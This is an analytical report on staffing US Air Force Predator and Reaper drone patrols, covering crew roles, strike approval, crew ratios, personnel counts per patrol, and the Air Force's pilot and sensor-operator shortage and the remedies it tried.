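# Staffing remotely piloted aircraft: crews, costs and the pressure to give each operator more aircraft

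## How a Reaper patrol works and who controls the aircraft

The US Air Force uses the term remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) for an aircraft that carries no one and that people on the ground control over a radio or satellite link. It has relied mainly on two armed types, the Predator and the Reaper. According to the Air Force's 2015 fact sheet *MQ-1B Predator*, the Predator entered service in 1996 as a reconnaissance aircraft and gained Hellfire missiles in 2002. The Air Force retired it in 2018. Its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, became operational in 2007. The Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, current to January 2025, lists intelligence collection as the aircraft's main job and attack as its second, with weapons that include up to eight Hellfires and guided bombs. A Reaper may watch one road for most of a day before anything happens there, and nothing may happen at all.

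Commanders request this surveillance in combat lines. A combat line is the capacity to keep one aircraft almost continuously over a region, 24 hours a day. Older sources call it a combat air patrol (CAP) or an orbit, and "patrol" is the plain word for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) that the Air Force flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. Clausen's *Total Force wingmen enable MQ-1, MQ-9 mission*, an article for the Air Force's news service, is nearly right in describing 60 lines as 60 aircraft in the air at every hour of the year. But GAO's definition includes the flight to and from the target area, so a line based far from its target can provide less than 24 hours of surveillance a day.

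One aircraft cannot keep up a continuous patrol alone. The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing* gives the basic Reaper's endurance as more than 20 hours unarmed but only somewhat over 12 with weapons. An armed patrol therefore takes about two flights a day, each with its own take-off and landing.

### From take-off to landing

A patrol starts as an order from a joint combatant commander, the officer who directs US forces in one part of the world. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* traces such an order down to the squadron that carries it out. An officer in the wing's operations center told Clausen that before any planning they had to work out "where we're going to get the manpower needed to fly the aircraft". They turned to the launch site, control stations and aircraft after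 that.

For most of the Reaper's history, the Air Force divided each flight between crews in different countries, a method it calls remote split operations. A small team called the launch and recovery element works near the runway with its own ground control station, the room that serves as a cockpit. Its pilot taxis and takes off over a direct radio link. The *SLR* from Creech Air Force Base, the Nevada base that flies many of the missions, says manual take-offs and landings use the direct link because the satellite link has a time delay.

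After take-off a second crew, the mission control element, takes over by satellite, usually from the United States. Under the U.S. Air Force's operating manual for the aircraft, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the launch crew may not take off with a known fault unless the receiving crew accepts it. The launch pilot tells the receiving pilot how ground staff have loaded the aircraft and which defects remain open. The receiving pilot must know the state of both the aircraft and the control station before taking command.

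Crews relieve one another during the long patrol, changing one seat at a time so that somebody is always watching. Each person leaving briefs their replacement, and the incoming pilot makes the final decision on whether it is safe to change over. The crew checks the fuel, oil, electrical systems, engine and data link at least once an hour.

The crew also keeps an up-to-date "emergency mission", the route the aircraft will follow if the link fails. According to Bentley (2022), *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a Reaper that loses contact can fly itself to a preset area until the crew regains control. Nobody controls the aircraft during that time, so its safety depends on how carefully the pilot planned the route beforehand.

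At the end of the patrol, the aircraft returns within direct radio range of its base, typically 70 nautical miles, and the local crew takes control again and lands it. Splitting control this way kept most of the people at home. According to GAO, it also allows several aircraft to be flown from one place, simplifies command and makes supply easier.

This arrangement, called remote split operations, is now being replaced by one in which a single distant crew flies the whole mission. Air Combat Command reported that in July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada taxied a Reaper by satellite and took off from Creech, 55.6 miles away, using an automatic system for the part that the satellite delay had made hard. The Air Force's fact sheet of January 2025 still listed remote split operations as the primary method, but Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) described a crew in the continental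 United States that runs the entire mission by satellite. In *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (Nieberg, 2026), Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, said that launch crews used to deploy around the world only to take off and land, but an ordinary crew can now do both from anywhere.

The change reduces the number of pilots and sensor operators who have to travel. It saves far fewer of the people who work on the aircraft, because someone still has to fuel, arm and repair it wherever it lands. The 2023 manual requires a fire guard at every engine start and a disarming check on any aircraft carrying weapons before it taxis back. A pilot in the local team is still responsible for reviewing the aircraft's maintenance forms, even when a distant crew performs the take-off.

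### The crew and the people behind it

The pilot, usually a commissioned officer, flies the aircraft, commands the mission and is responsible for planning it. The sensor operator, an enlisted airman in the next seat, steers the cameras and guides the weapon, which for a laser-guided missile means keeping the laser on the target until impact. The sensor operator also monitors the flight path on departure and arrival, warns the pilot of other aircraft, worsening weather or high ground, and calls off a landing if the approach drifts outside set limits.

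The pilot and sensor operator are the crew. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, often works alongside them, passing on what others know about the area and the target and sending back the crew's questions. Sources differ on whether to count the coordinator as a standard member of the team. Clausen treats the coordinator as one of three members of the mission control element, while the U.S. Air Force added one to the basic Predator crew only "when required". Two documents can therefore report the same number of crews but mean different numbers of people.

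Analysts in a separate cell, commonly at another base, watch the video as it arrives, interpret it and pass their findings to the crew, the troops on the ground and the commanders who asked for the patrol. The military calls this work processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). The analysts cannot steer the aircraft or release a weapon, but a strike may depend on them because they can spend time counting the people in a courtyard while the pilot and sensor operator manage the aircraft and camera. With maintainers, weather forecasters and others included, one round-the-clock patrol needs well over a hundred people.

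### Who decides on a weapon release

Several people have a part in the decision to strike, and most of them are nowhere near the control station. Commanders set the rules of engagement for the region in advance and add special instructions for the operation. The request for a particular strike often comes from troops on the ground through a joint terminal attack controller, a service member qualified to direct attacking aircraft from a forward position. Pilots can receive such requests early in their careers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* (2019) includes a training commander's account of a pilot who received one, in the standard "nine-line" format, on first sitting down in the control station in combat. Either the controller or a commander clears the attack. How senior that commander must be depends on the rules in force, the kind of target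 and the risk to civilians.

A crew that has been cleared to fire must still positively identify the target before releasing a weapon. The pilot announces that the master arm switch is on and pulls the trigger, while the sensor operator handles the laser. The U.S. Air Force has crews brief clearance to engage, release criteria and abort options as separate items, and a crew that has clearance can still break off if the situation changes. Crews also influence events earlier. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*, a Reaper airman says that crews spend hours talking with the units they support, by radio or secure chat, and can recommend a more suitable action than the one requested.

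Two crew members make the last human check before a missile leaves the aircraft, during the busiest minutes of their shift. They remain responsible for that check even after an officer has approved the strike. The officer sees only what the crew and the analysts have shown or described, unless a unit on the ground supplies another view of the target.

### Flying, supervising and approving

Flying an aircraft means steering it, either by hand or by giving the autopilot a heading and a height. Supervising an aircraft that flies itself means watching what the automation does, understanding it, and stepping in when it goes wrong. Approving an attack means judging whether a weapon may strike a particular target at that moment under the rules in force, and the person who does this may never have touched the controls.

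Reaper crews already move between flying and supervising within a single patrol. The aircraft can take off and land automatically, but it still requires a human crew for safety of flight, a spokesperson for the Air Force's Reaper training wing said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. During an automatic landing, the sensor operator watches the approach as in a manual one and calls for another attempt if it goes wrong. Automation has changed what the pilot and sensor operator do during takeoff and landing, but both are still needed.

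The number of people needed at a Reaper's controls changes during a flight. Under the 2023 manual, one qualified pilot may fly the aircraft with the other seat empty during quiet stretches above 2,000 feet. A second person must be present in what the Air Force calls critical phases of flight: taxi, take-off, approach and landing, anything below 2,000 feet, handovers between launch and mission crews, some flights near borders, any use of the laser, and an attack from the first maneuver to impact. When the crew uses a live weapon with the laser, the person working the laser must be a sensor operator, either qualified or in training under the manual's rules. Any staffing savings would come from the quiet hours, but a quiet hour can become an attack within minutes, so the second person must be close by and already know what is going on.

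Besides keeping an armed aircraft flying safely, its supervisors have to watch the weapon system closely enough to understand what it is doing, decide on the use of force and stop it in time. Formal requirements for human control over lethal force, such as the US demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment", depend on this in practice. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person has approved that attack. A system with a human on the loop can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

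The Reaper is an in-the-loop weapon because a pilot has to pull the trigger. This requirement doesn't guarantee good supervision, since a pilot counts as in the loop and can fire whether they have followed a vehicle for three hours or turned to it thirty seconds ago.

### Two ratios for counting operators

The crew ratio, the number of crews assigned to each combat line, shows how thinly a force has spread its people. A ratio of 10:1 means ten crews for one line. Each line needs many more crews than are at work at any moment. If each crew flew an eight-hour shift, three would fill one day, and the others would cover days off, leave, illness and training.

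The operator-to-vehicle ratio is the number of aircraft that one operator controls at the same time. Writers express one operator with four aircraft as either 1:4 or 4:1. This report puts the operator first, as in 1:4, and raising the ratio means giving each operator more aircraft. An ordinary Reaper patrol has two people at the controls of one aircraft. The Air Force calls it multi-aircraft control when one pilot or crew flies several aircraft at once.

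Having too few crews per line and giving each operator more aircraft both weaken supervision, but in different ways. Too few crews means longer shifts and less time for rest and training, so the person watching is tired or underprepared. More aircraft per operator means that even a rested and well-trained person spends less time looking at each one. A force can do both at once without taking control of the weapons away from the pilot or changing the rules of engagement. How many people does it take to supervise an armed aircraft, and what happens to that supervision when people are scarce or expensive?

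## Counting the people one round-the-clock patrol needs

The US Air Force usually says one Predator or Reaper patrol needs about 170 people. In *Apples and Oranges*, a short news item in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force spokesman Maj. Richard Johnson put the figure for the RQ-4 Global Hawk at about 260, some 160 of them imagery analysts. The Global Hawk is a larger, unarmed aircraft that watches wide areas from high altitude. Johnson warned against comparing the two numbers directly, because the Global Hawk collects far more information and turning it into usable intelligence takes many people.

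The item has no date, but its figure of 170 is close to one that McClatchy reported around the end of 2011. McClatchy wrote that the Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, and Grumble (2012) copied the passage to an airline pilots' forum that January. McClatchy's figure for the Global Hawk was 300, compared with the item's 260. The Predator has since retired, and Reaper crews have learned to take off by satellite, so these totals alone are not a sound basis for staffing a new squadron. They also don't show whether a proposed cut would affect the people watching a target or those changing an engine.

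### The jobs behind the total

The Guardian's 2015 chart *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* divides the people by job. *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017) uses the same number for each job and adds a subtotal for each of the three groups, which confirms where each job belongs. Deptula is a retired general who was the Air Force's first deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

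| Job | Mission control | Launch and recovery | Analysis cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 4 | | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 4 | | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 | | | 10 |
| Maintainers | 8 | 55 | 14 | 77 |
| Video analysts | | | 30 | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | | | 12 | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | | | 16 | 16 |
| Leadership and administration | 16 | | 23 | 39 |
| Sum of the jobs | 54 | 63 | 95 | 212 |

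The jobs Deptula listed add up to 212 people, but his subtotals add up to 210, which he rounded to about 200. He gave launch and recovery a subtotal of 61, although the jobs he listed there add up to 63. The two extra people may be one pilot and one sensor operator. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief by Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put three of each in the launch team, which would make Deptula's subtotal correct.

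The Guardian's jobs add up to 42 more people than the Air Force's 170, mostly because its analysis cell is larger. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, included a staffing chart from the same period as the 168. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* reported the chart's numbers for a Predator patrol as 76 maintainers and 52 analysts. The maintainers nearly match The Guardian's 77, but The Guardian's analysis cell has 81 people even without its own maintainers, 29 more than the board counted. If the board's total was about 170, the remaining difference is a dozen or so crew members, coordinators and leaders.

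The counts are similar once the analysis cell is excluded. Subtracting the board's 52 analysts from 170 leaves 118 people. The Guardian's mission control and launch groups total 117, and CSIS counted 108, with 49 in mission control and 59 in launch and recovery. A fair estimate for flying and maintaining one patrol under the older arrangement, with a launch team abroad, is therefore 110 to 120 people. Analysis adds about 50 to 95 more, depending on the sensors and on whether the count includes the cell's leaders, tactics staff and technicians. Only 42 of The Guardian's 95 analysis staff work directly on video or signals.

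The Global Hawk counts don't agree nearly as well. Johnson's 260 people included some 160 imagery analysts, which leaves about 100 for every other job, yet the Defense Science Board counted 108 maintainers alone. The board also counted only 96 analysts. Air Force officials were evidently including different jobs in a patrol, even for the same aircraft at roughly the same time.

Maintainers are the largest group in the Predator and Reaper counts because one patrol needs four aircraft. Time described the usual division as three in the region and one at home for training. Pilots and sensor operators make up 28 of the 212 people in The Guardian's count, about 13 percent. Controlling take-off by satellite could eliminate launch crews, but that would remove only eight people, and the 55 maintainers beside the runway would stay.

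The Defense Science Board thought the way the Air Force acquired these aircraft had increased the number of people each patrol needed. The Air Force had rushed demonstration systems into war, and their designers had given little thought to what work a computer could take over. Crews then used the aircraft in ways nobody had planned for, and commanders added people to make up for the systems' limitations. By 2012, the board wrote, the Air Force was calling this its most critical staffing problem.

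Cutting the leadership and tactics posts leaves the same number of people at the controls, but those people may arrive less prepared. Air Combat Command described what some of these posts do when it counted more than 30 Air Force specialties behind one patrol. A squadron's director of operations is responsible for scheduling, training, plans, and weapons and tactics. These offices check that a crew has the right training for the weapon it will carry and the region it will fly over. The Guardian also mentioned lawyers among those in constant contact with the crews, but neither its list nor Deptula's includes them or the instructors who train replacements.

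### Why one pair of seats takes ten crews

The standard Reaper line has ten crews in mission control, a ratio the Air Force later made its official minimum. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, described the typical active-duty squadron as responsible for five lines. Such a squadron needs 50 pilots and 50 sensor operators, not counting other staff. For the Global Hawk, the ratio was 15:1.

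Ten crews sharing the 168 hours in a week would each spend 16.8 hours in the seat. The rest of their time has to cover days off, leave, illness and training. Norton also listed administrative duties and professional education, and crews need time for briefings and handovers.

Absences and work outside the seat quickly use up the spare time. Suppose each person works 45 weeks a year after leave, public holidays and sickness, and every eight hours in the seat require two more for briefing, handover and debriefing. Both figures are assumptions that a squadron should replace with its own.

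| Crews per line | Seat hours per week, averaged over the year | Seat hours in a week at work | With briefing and handover | Left from a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.8 | 19.4 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 40.4 | none |

The hours in the last column must cover simulator sessions, check flights, courses, paperwork and any teaching that experienced crews give new ones. With ten crews, each crew member has about two working days a week for these tasks. With eight, that falls to little more than one day, and with six, to nothing. To keep the 15.7 hours available in a ten-crew squadron, a member of a six-crew squadron would have to work about 56 hours every week.

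Each shift needs the same briefing and handover even when a squadron loses crews. In Air Combat Command's description, an analyst briefs the pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator on the terrain, the armed groups in the area and their habits. The three then go through tactics and safety checklists and confirm that everyone is fit to fly. When there are fewer crews, each attends more briefings, and a tired squadron will be tempted to shorten them.

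Leave and sickness add more to each remaining crew's hours in a small squadron than in a large one. If one of ten crews is away, the other nine average 18.7 hours a week in the seat. If one of eight is away, the rest average 24 hours, and if one of six is away, 33.6. Two absences at once, which a flu season or a training course can easily cause, leave a six-crew line with four crews flying 42 hours a week each, not counting briefings.

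Units short of crews usually cut training first, because a missed simulator session doesn't stop that day's patrol. CSIS found this among Predator and Reaper units, where constant combat flying left little time for qualification training, upgrade training, professional education or leave. A squadron that stops upgrading its experienced pilots will later run short of instructors, so new crews will take longer to qualify and the crew ratio will stay low.

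Cutting crews also saves few people. Going from ten crews to six removes eight people from a patrol of 212, less than 4 percent, and gives each remaining pilot and sensor operator two-thirds more hours at the controls. Pilots cost more to train than most of the others, so the cut saves a larger share of the money than of the staff. Still, most of the positions a force could cut from a patrol are in other jobs. Anyone judging whether a force can supervise its weapons should look at the 20 pilots and sensor operators before looking at the total.

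The ratio applies to each seat separately, so a line with ten pilots and seven sensor operators has seven crews when the job needs both people. It also has to be based on actual staff, so a line with money for ten crews but only eight in post belongs in the eight-crew row of the table.

A round-the-clock patrol can need more than 168 flying hours a week. If a commander wants no gap over the target, the relief aircraft must arrive before the first one leaves, so for a while two aircraft need crews. In a planning example for 50 patrols, Deptula allowed for seven more aircraft in transit at any moment and assigned 70 additional pilots to fly them. Without those pilots, the average for ten crews covering one patrol would rise from 16.8 to about 19 hours a week per crew.

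The same division works for the rest of the staff. Keeping one chair filled day and night takes at least 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, before any leave or training. The 30 video analysts can fill seven chairs at most, and at the crews' own ratio of ten people per chair they would fill three. A staffing table that shows a larger analysis team on duty at three in the morning includes people who are off shift.

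### Whether uncrewed aircraft need more people than crewed ones

Air Force officers have often said that drones need more people than crewed aircraft do. Pawlyk (2018), in *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*, reported that Lt. Gen. Steven Kwast, who then ran the Air Force's training command, put crewed aviation at roughly 1.5 people per aircraft and drones at about 10 each at any given time. Kwast called the existing way of gathering intelligence too expensive and argued for a cheaper one.

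Kwast's 1.5 can't include everyone involved, since it takes more people than that to keep a fighter airworthy. Both of his numbers look like crew ratios, because fighter squadrons commonly have between one and two pilots per aircraft and a Reaper line has ten crews. If so, he compared crews per aircraft with crews per patrol. A patrol has four aircraft, so ten crews are 2.5 per aircraft, which is about two-thirds more than 1.5 rather than nearly seven times as many.

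The Guardian's 212 people come to 53 for each of the four aircraft, or 29 without the analysis cell. The Economist's figure of "more than 80 people" per Reaper, which Defense Media Network repeated, is higher than both. To compare the Reaper and Global Hawk with crewed aircraft, CSIS used Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates of the military personnel behind a standard unit of 12 aircraft, including indirect support and overhead. The Reaper fell toward the lower end of the range for crewed bombers, fighters and transport aircraft, and the Global Hawk in the middle.

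That ranking may favor the Reaper because CBO's estimates leave out civilians and contractors. Norton found that the Air Force used contractors mostly to maintain these aircraft at deployed bases, where the largest group in the patrol works. Neither figure includes analysts. CBO has revised its estimates since CSIS used them, first in *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) and again in a 2025 spreadsheet of the same title, which lists personnel numbers and annual operating costs and reflects the 2025 budget request. The spreadsheet is a good starting point for comparing types of unit today, but converting a unit into patrols requires the crew ratio and the number of aircraft per line.

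CSIS analyzed Air Force cost data for 2010 to 2017 and found that the military and civilian staff for one Predator cost roughly as much as those for one F-16 fighter, and the staff for one Reaper about as much as those for one F-22. Crewed surveillance aircraft, such as the E-3 and E-8 radar planes, had some of the highest staff costs per aircraft.

CSIS concluded that staff cost considerably less per flying hour on remotely piloted aircraft than on crewed surveillance aircraft, because staff costs stay largely fixed however much an aircraft flies, and the remote types fly more. The average Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours in its busiest year, and the average Predator more than 1,300. Most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800, although the small MC-12 also passed 1,500 during a surge. This measure can mislead a reader concerned with supervision, because it improves whenever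 the same people fly more, so a line with six exhausted crews scores better than a line with ten rested ones.

Counting people per sortie makes the Predator look more labor-intensive than a manned aircraft. Lt. Col. Rob Perrin, a reservist who volunteered to retrain as a Predator pilot, said that it "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". Air & Space Forces Magazine summarized the report containing his remark, which Janae Daniels wrote for the Arnold Engineering Development Center, where he worked. Perrin explained that crews reach the end of their duty day while the aircraft still has fuel, so a fresh crew takes over. McClatchy likewise compared 168 people for a Predator with fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. But the 168 people covered 24 hours of flying, while an F-16 mission lasts a few hours. Filling the day would take six four-hour F-16 missions. These would need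 fewer than 600 people in total, since the same mechanics can work on more than one flight, but more than the staff of a single mission.

A remote aircraft probably needs fewer people for a continuous patrol than a crewed one doing the same job. Norton suggested treating a Reaper line's ten pilots and ten sensor operators as a single aircrew of 20. That is close to the 14 people aboard an AC-130H gunship and the 21 to 34 aboard an E-8C, which tracks vehicles on the ground by radar. His comparison favors the crewed aircraft, because the 20 cover every hour of the year while the others cover one flight. At ten crews per line, a permanent gunship patrol would take 140 aircrew and a permanent E-8C patrol at least 210. No air force has to staff the crewed aircraft that way, and the three aircraft do different work, but the calculation shows how much of the Reaper's staffing is due to flying around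 the clock.

Counting analysts can reverse the result. CSIS left them out because the same camera flown for the same hours produces the same video to study, whether or not the pilot is on board, so it attributed their cost to the demand for surveillance rather than the type of aircraft. That reasoning is right for choosing between aircraft, but someone staffing a patrol must still find those 50 to 95 people. It also works less well in comparisons with an aircraft like the E-8C, whose crew count already includes the part of its analysis team that flies on board.

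The two organizations most favorable to remote aircraft had ties to the business. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped fund the CSIS brief. The Mitchell Institute, which published Deptula's study claiming that these aircraft are more affordable to operate where the threat is low, belongs to the Air Force Association. Even so, CSIS reported a result its sponsor had little reason to welcome, which was that remote aircraft added to crewed flying instead of replacing it. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in the 2017 fiscal year, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft, and the crewed aircraft did not fly less as a result. Commanders used the new capacity as fast as it arrived. Whatever each patrol saved per hour, the Air Force needed more people in total because it was flying so many more patrols.

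## The US Air Force's crew shortage and its remedies

The Air Force added patrols faster than it could find crews for them. It went from 33 combat lines in 2008 to the Pentagon's goal of 65 by January 2015, then dropped back to 60 that spring. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force senior leadership addresses need to stabilize RPA enterprise* (2015), the force could sustain 55 lines in January 2015. Because crews meant for 55 lines were covering 65, each line had about 85 percent of its planned crews.

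The crews made up the difference by working longer weeks. *The RPA Problem* (Hebert, 2015), an Air Force Magazine editorial, described a normal schedule of 12-hour days, six on and two off, which averages 63 hours a week. During a surge, when the Air Force temporarily flew extra patrols, crews worked seven such days and had one off, averaging about 74 hours a week. By the earlier estimate, a squadron with only six crews per line would need 56 hours a week. The Air Force had surged nine times in eight years, sometimes for months.

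The shortage was also worse than the official numbers suggested, because the Air Force had set its target too low. GAO's *Air Force* reported in 2014 that when the service calculated in 2008 how many crews some units needed for each line, it left out part of those units' work. Officials agreed that the ratio was too low, but the Air Force had not updated it, and squadrons were operating below even that level. The service also had no minimum crew ratio, although its guidance warned that low ratios reduce combat capability and flight safety.

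In April 2015 Gen. Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service was training about 180 people a year in a system built for 300, and losing about 240 a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lt. Gen. Robert Otto, who headed Air Force intelligence, put the net loss at four pilots a month. In the magazine's *How Do You Spell Relief?* he said the service was losing another patrol every two months as a result. His figures imply eight pilots per patrol, two fewer than the standard count.

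Many of the 240 were moving to crewed aircraft rather than resigning. The Air Force had staffed its patrols partly with pilots on loan from crewed aircraft and new graduates of crewed-aircraft training. Both groups expected to fly crewed aircraft after one tour. GAO found that these temporary pilots made up about 42 percent of the force in December 2013. A force staffed this way loses a large share of its pilots every few years, even if they all like the work.

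Training replacement crews required instructors, who were even scarcer. The training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which teach most active-duty Reaper pilots, had 63 percent of their planned staff in 2015. Welsh said that half of the instructors in training units were flying combat missions every day. If those instructors did no teaching, students had less than a third of the planned teaching staff. Operational squadrons could not spare experienced crews to teach, so the school produced too few graduates for those squadrons to release anyone.

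### What the Air Force tried

Flying less gave the quickest relief. Holloman Air Force Base's *Air Force moves to bring about RPA mission relief* (2015) records that Defense Secretary Ash Carter approved the cut from 65 lines to 60 in April 2015. The cut needed no new money or people, but commanders lost five patrols they had asked for. Otto thought the commanders could manage because allied Predators and Reapers and the Army's smaller Shadow drones brought the total to 90. The Air Force was still flying five more lines than it could sustain, and Welsh expected demand to rise again in each of the next three years.

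The Air Force planned to mobilize Guard and Reserve crews for three more patrols, and it asked recently qualified pilots to volunteer for 179 days with the most stretched units. It also moved $7.8 million into the program to pay for reserve duty days, more training capacity and contractors for some launch and recovery work. Guard and Reserve crews were already trained, so they were available sooner than new graduates. But leaders at one base told GAO that active-duty crews who wanted a break from constant combat moved to the Air National Guard or left the service. GAO's figures for staffing gaps cover only active duty, so a pilot who moved to the Guard and kept flying Reapers counts as a loss.

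Keeping some borrowed pilots past the end of their tours immediately stopped part of the loss, but it only postponed their departure, and the fleets that had lent them went without them for longer. Air Force officials told GAO that commanders had generally sent their less competitive pilots to remote aircraft. According to the service's own documents, those pilots tended to do worse on flight-safety evaluations than those who stayed. By September 2018 temporary pilots were down to 17 percent of the force. Promotion rates improved as specialists replaced them. In 2017 the Air Force promoted 15 of 20 eligible RPA pilots to lieutenant colonel, or 75 percent, compared with 72 to 83 percent for other kinds of pilot.

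Pay was harder to fix because policy had barred retention bonuses for pilots qualified only on uncrewed aircraft. In January 2015 the Air Force raised monthly incentive pay from $650 to $1,500 for RPA pilots nearing the end of their first commitment. Even if all 908 active-duty Predator and Reaper pilots had received it, the increase would have cost about $9.3 million a year. The Air Force added bonuses of up to $25,000 a year in fiscal 2016 and later raised the limit to $35,000. Among RPA pilots who had flown crewed aircraft, the share accepting a bonus rose from 55 percent in 2016 to 75 percent in 2019. Among those trained only on remote aircraft, it rose from 47 percent to 63 percent in 2017 and then fell to 53 percent. These specialists were a growing share of RPA pilots, reaching 64 percent by December 2019. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of retention because some pilots decline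 the bonus to keep the option of leaving, but stay anyway.

The response was clearer among sensor operators, who received special duty pay from November 2017 and reenlistment bonuses from October 2018. The share of first-term operators who reenlisted rose from 42 percent in fiscal 2017 to 64 percent in the first eight months of fiscal 2019, and the second-term share rose from 60 to 79 percent. The timing is consistent with the payments having helped, but GAO's data can't separate their effect from that of other changes in those years. In GAO's focus groups, senior sensor operators said the bonuses were too small to affect their decision, and some officials said contractors paid far more.

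The Air Force then enlarged its training classes. In 2016 Welsh told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would train 334 RPA pilots that year and 384 the next. Crews had gone from working six days in seven to working five. The service moved experienced people into the school to teach the larger classes, and Welsh had asked for fewer patrols so that it could do this. By March 2017 it had filled 137 of the 147 pilot instructor posts at Holloman, and it told Congress that it would sustain that level.

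In December 2015 the Air Force also agreed to train enlisted airmen as pilots, but only for the unarmed Global Hawk. By March 2018, 11 had qualified and were flying missions, and 30 more were in training. The program could free a few officers to fly the Reaper, but it was far too small to close a shortage of hundreds of pilots.

The Culture and Process Improvement Program, which Air Combat Command started in 2015, addressed the reasons people wanted to leave. It gathered nearly 2,500 comments from crews and others and turned them into 143 initiatives. Some gave crews more recognition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in April 2016 that units would become attack wings and that pilots could log combat hours even though they were not in a combat zone. Other initiatives changed working conditions, such as opening Reaper operations at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina so that crews could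 live somewhere other than the desert.

In June 2019 the Air Force declared the program almost 90 percent done, stopped tracking the last 17 initiatives and closed the office. GAO found that the office had often marked initiatives "complete" after passing them to someone else. The Air Force had marked a new Reaper wing complete although the wing did not exist. It had also agreed to rotate shifts every four to six months, but crews at the bases GAO visited still changed shifts every five to eight weeks. Crews said exhaustion, poor childcare and long drives to work made the job hard on families. An internal assessment at Creech estimated that staff lost 20,714 working hours a year to medical trips, equal to the working time of 11.5 people.

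On November 30, 2015, the Air Force set a staffing minimum of ten crews per combat line on the chief of staff's orders. A manpower standard formalized the minimum in March 2017 and also counted the support staff a squadron needs. GAO had asked for the staffing level below which a unit could not operate without unacceptable risk to its mission and to safety. Air Force officials described a narrower use for the minimum, as a clear standard for answering requests for forces. Planners can cite it when refusing another patrol, but it provides no additional crews, and GAO mentions no consequence in its follow-up for a squadron that falls below it.

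The most expensive remedy was the combat-to-dwell policy, approved by the chief of staff in January 2017. The Pentagon's ordinary rules on dwell, the time a unit spends out of combat, covered people who deployed abroad, so crews who fought from Nevada and drove home had no right to a break. Under the new policy, a squadron would either fight or train at any one time. Another squadron has to fly the patrols of one that is out of combat, so the Air Force planned a new wing and aimed to implement the policy fully by fiscal 2024.

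### Why the gap remained

GAO compared the posts that Congress had funded with the trained people in them.

| Active-duty group | Date | Authorized | Assigned | Missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 260 | 22% |
| Pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 332 | 20% |
| Sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 358 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors, Holloman | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 37 | 25% |
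| Sensor operator instructors, Holloman | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 59 | 42% |

The remedies helped the force gain 412 pilots in four years, an increase of 45 percent, and by 2019 it had more than enough to fill every post authorized in 2015. But the Air Force had added 484 authorized posts in the meantime. Welsh had predicted in 2016 that the shortfall, then about 250 pilots, would disappear by the end of fiscal 2017. With losses of 240 a year, classes of 334 and 384 would add 238 pilots, roughly enough to close the gap if the number of posts stayed the same. The Air Force, however, was adding posts to give crews the breaks it had promised them.

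Much of the increase corrected an earlier undercount. The 2008 ratio had left out some of the crews' work and made no allowance for rest. Once the Air Force counted more of the work, the target rose as fast as new graduates arrived. The 20 percent gap in 2019 was therefore measured against a higher target than the 22 percent gap in 2015. Crews in 2019 were probably better off, as the shorter working week suggests, although GAO's totals cover the whole career field and don't give the crew ratio in any one squadron.

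Departures also limited how far the force could grow. If yearly intake and the share of pilots leaving stay constant, the force levels off at the intake divided by that share. Air Combat Command officials told GAO they assumed they would have to replace about 30 percent of RPA pilots every year. With 384 graduates a year, the force would level off at 384 ÷ 0.30, or 1,280 pilots. The Air Force had 1,320 in September 2019. To keep 1,652 pilots, it would have had to train about 496 a year or reduce yearly losses to 23 percent. This is a rough estimate, since some graduates fly other aircraft and the 30 percent was a planning assumption, but it suggests that by 2019 the larger classes had already produced most of the growth they could.

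The same calculation gives a worse result for 2015. Losing 240 of 908 pilots is about 26 percent a year, and at that rate 180 graduates a year could have sustained only about 680 pilots. Without larger classes or new loans of pilots from other fleets, the Air Force would have lost a quarter of its pilots and the patrols they flew.

The staffing gap for sensor operators widened from under 10 percent in fiscal 2016, even as more of them reenlisted. Recruitment was part of the reason. Between 2015 and 2019 the Air Force recruited an average of 88 percent of its target for sensor operators, compared with 95 percent for pilots, and about 11 percent of sensor operator candidates failed a screening during basic training.

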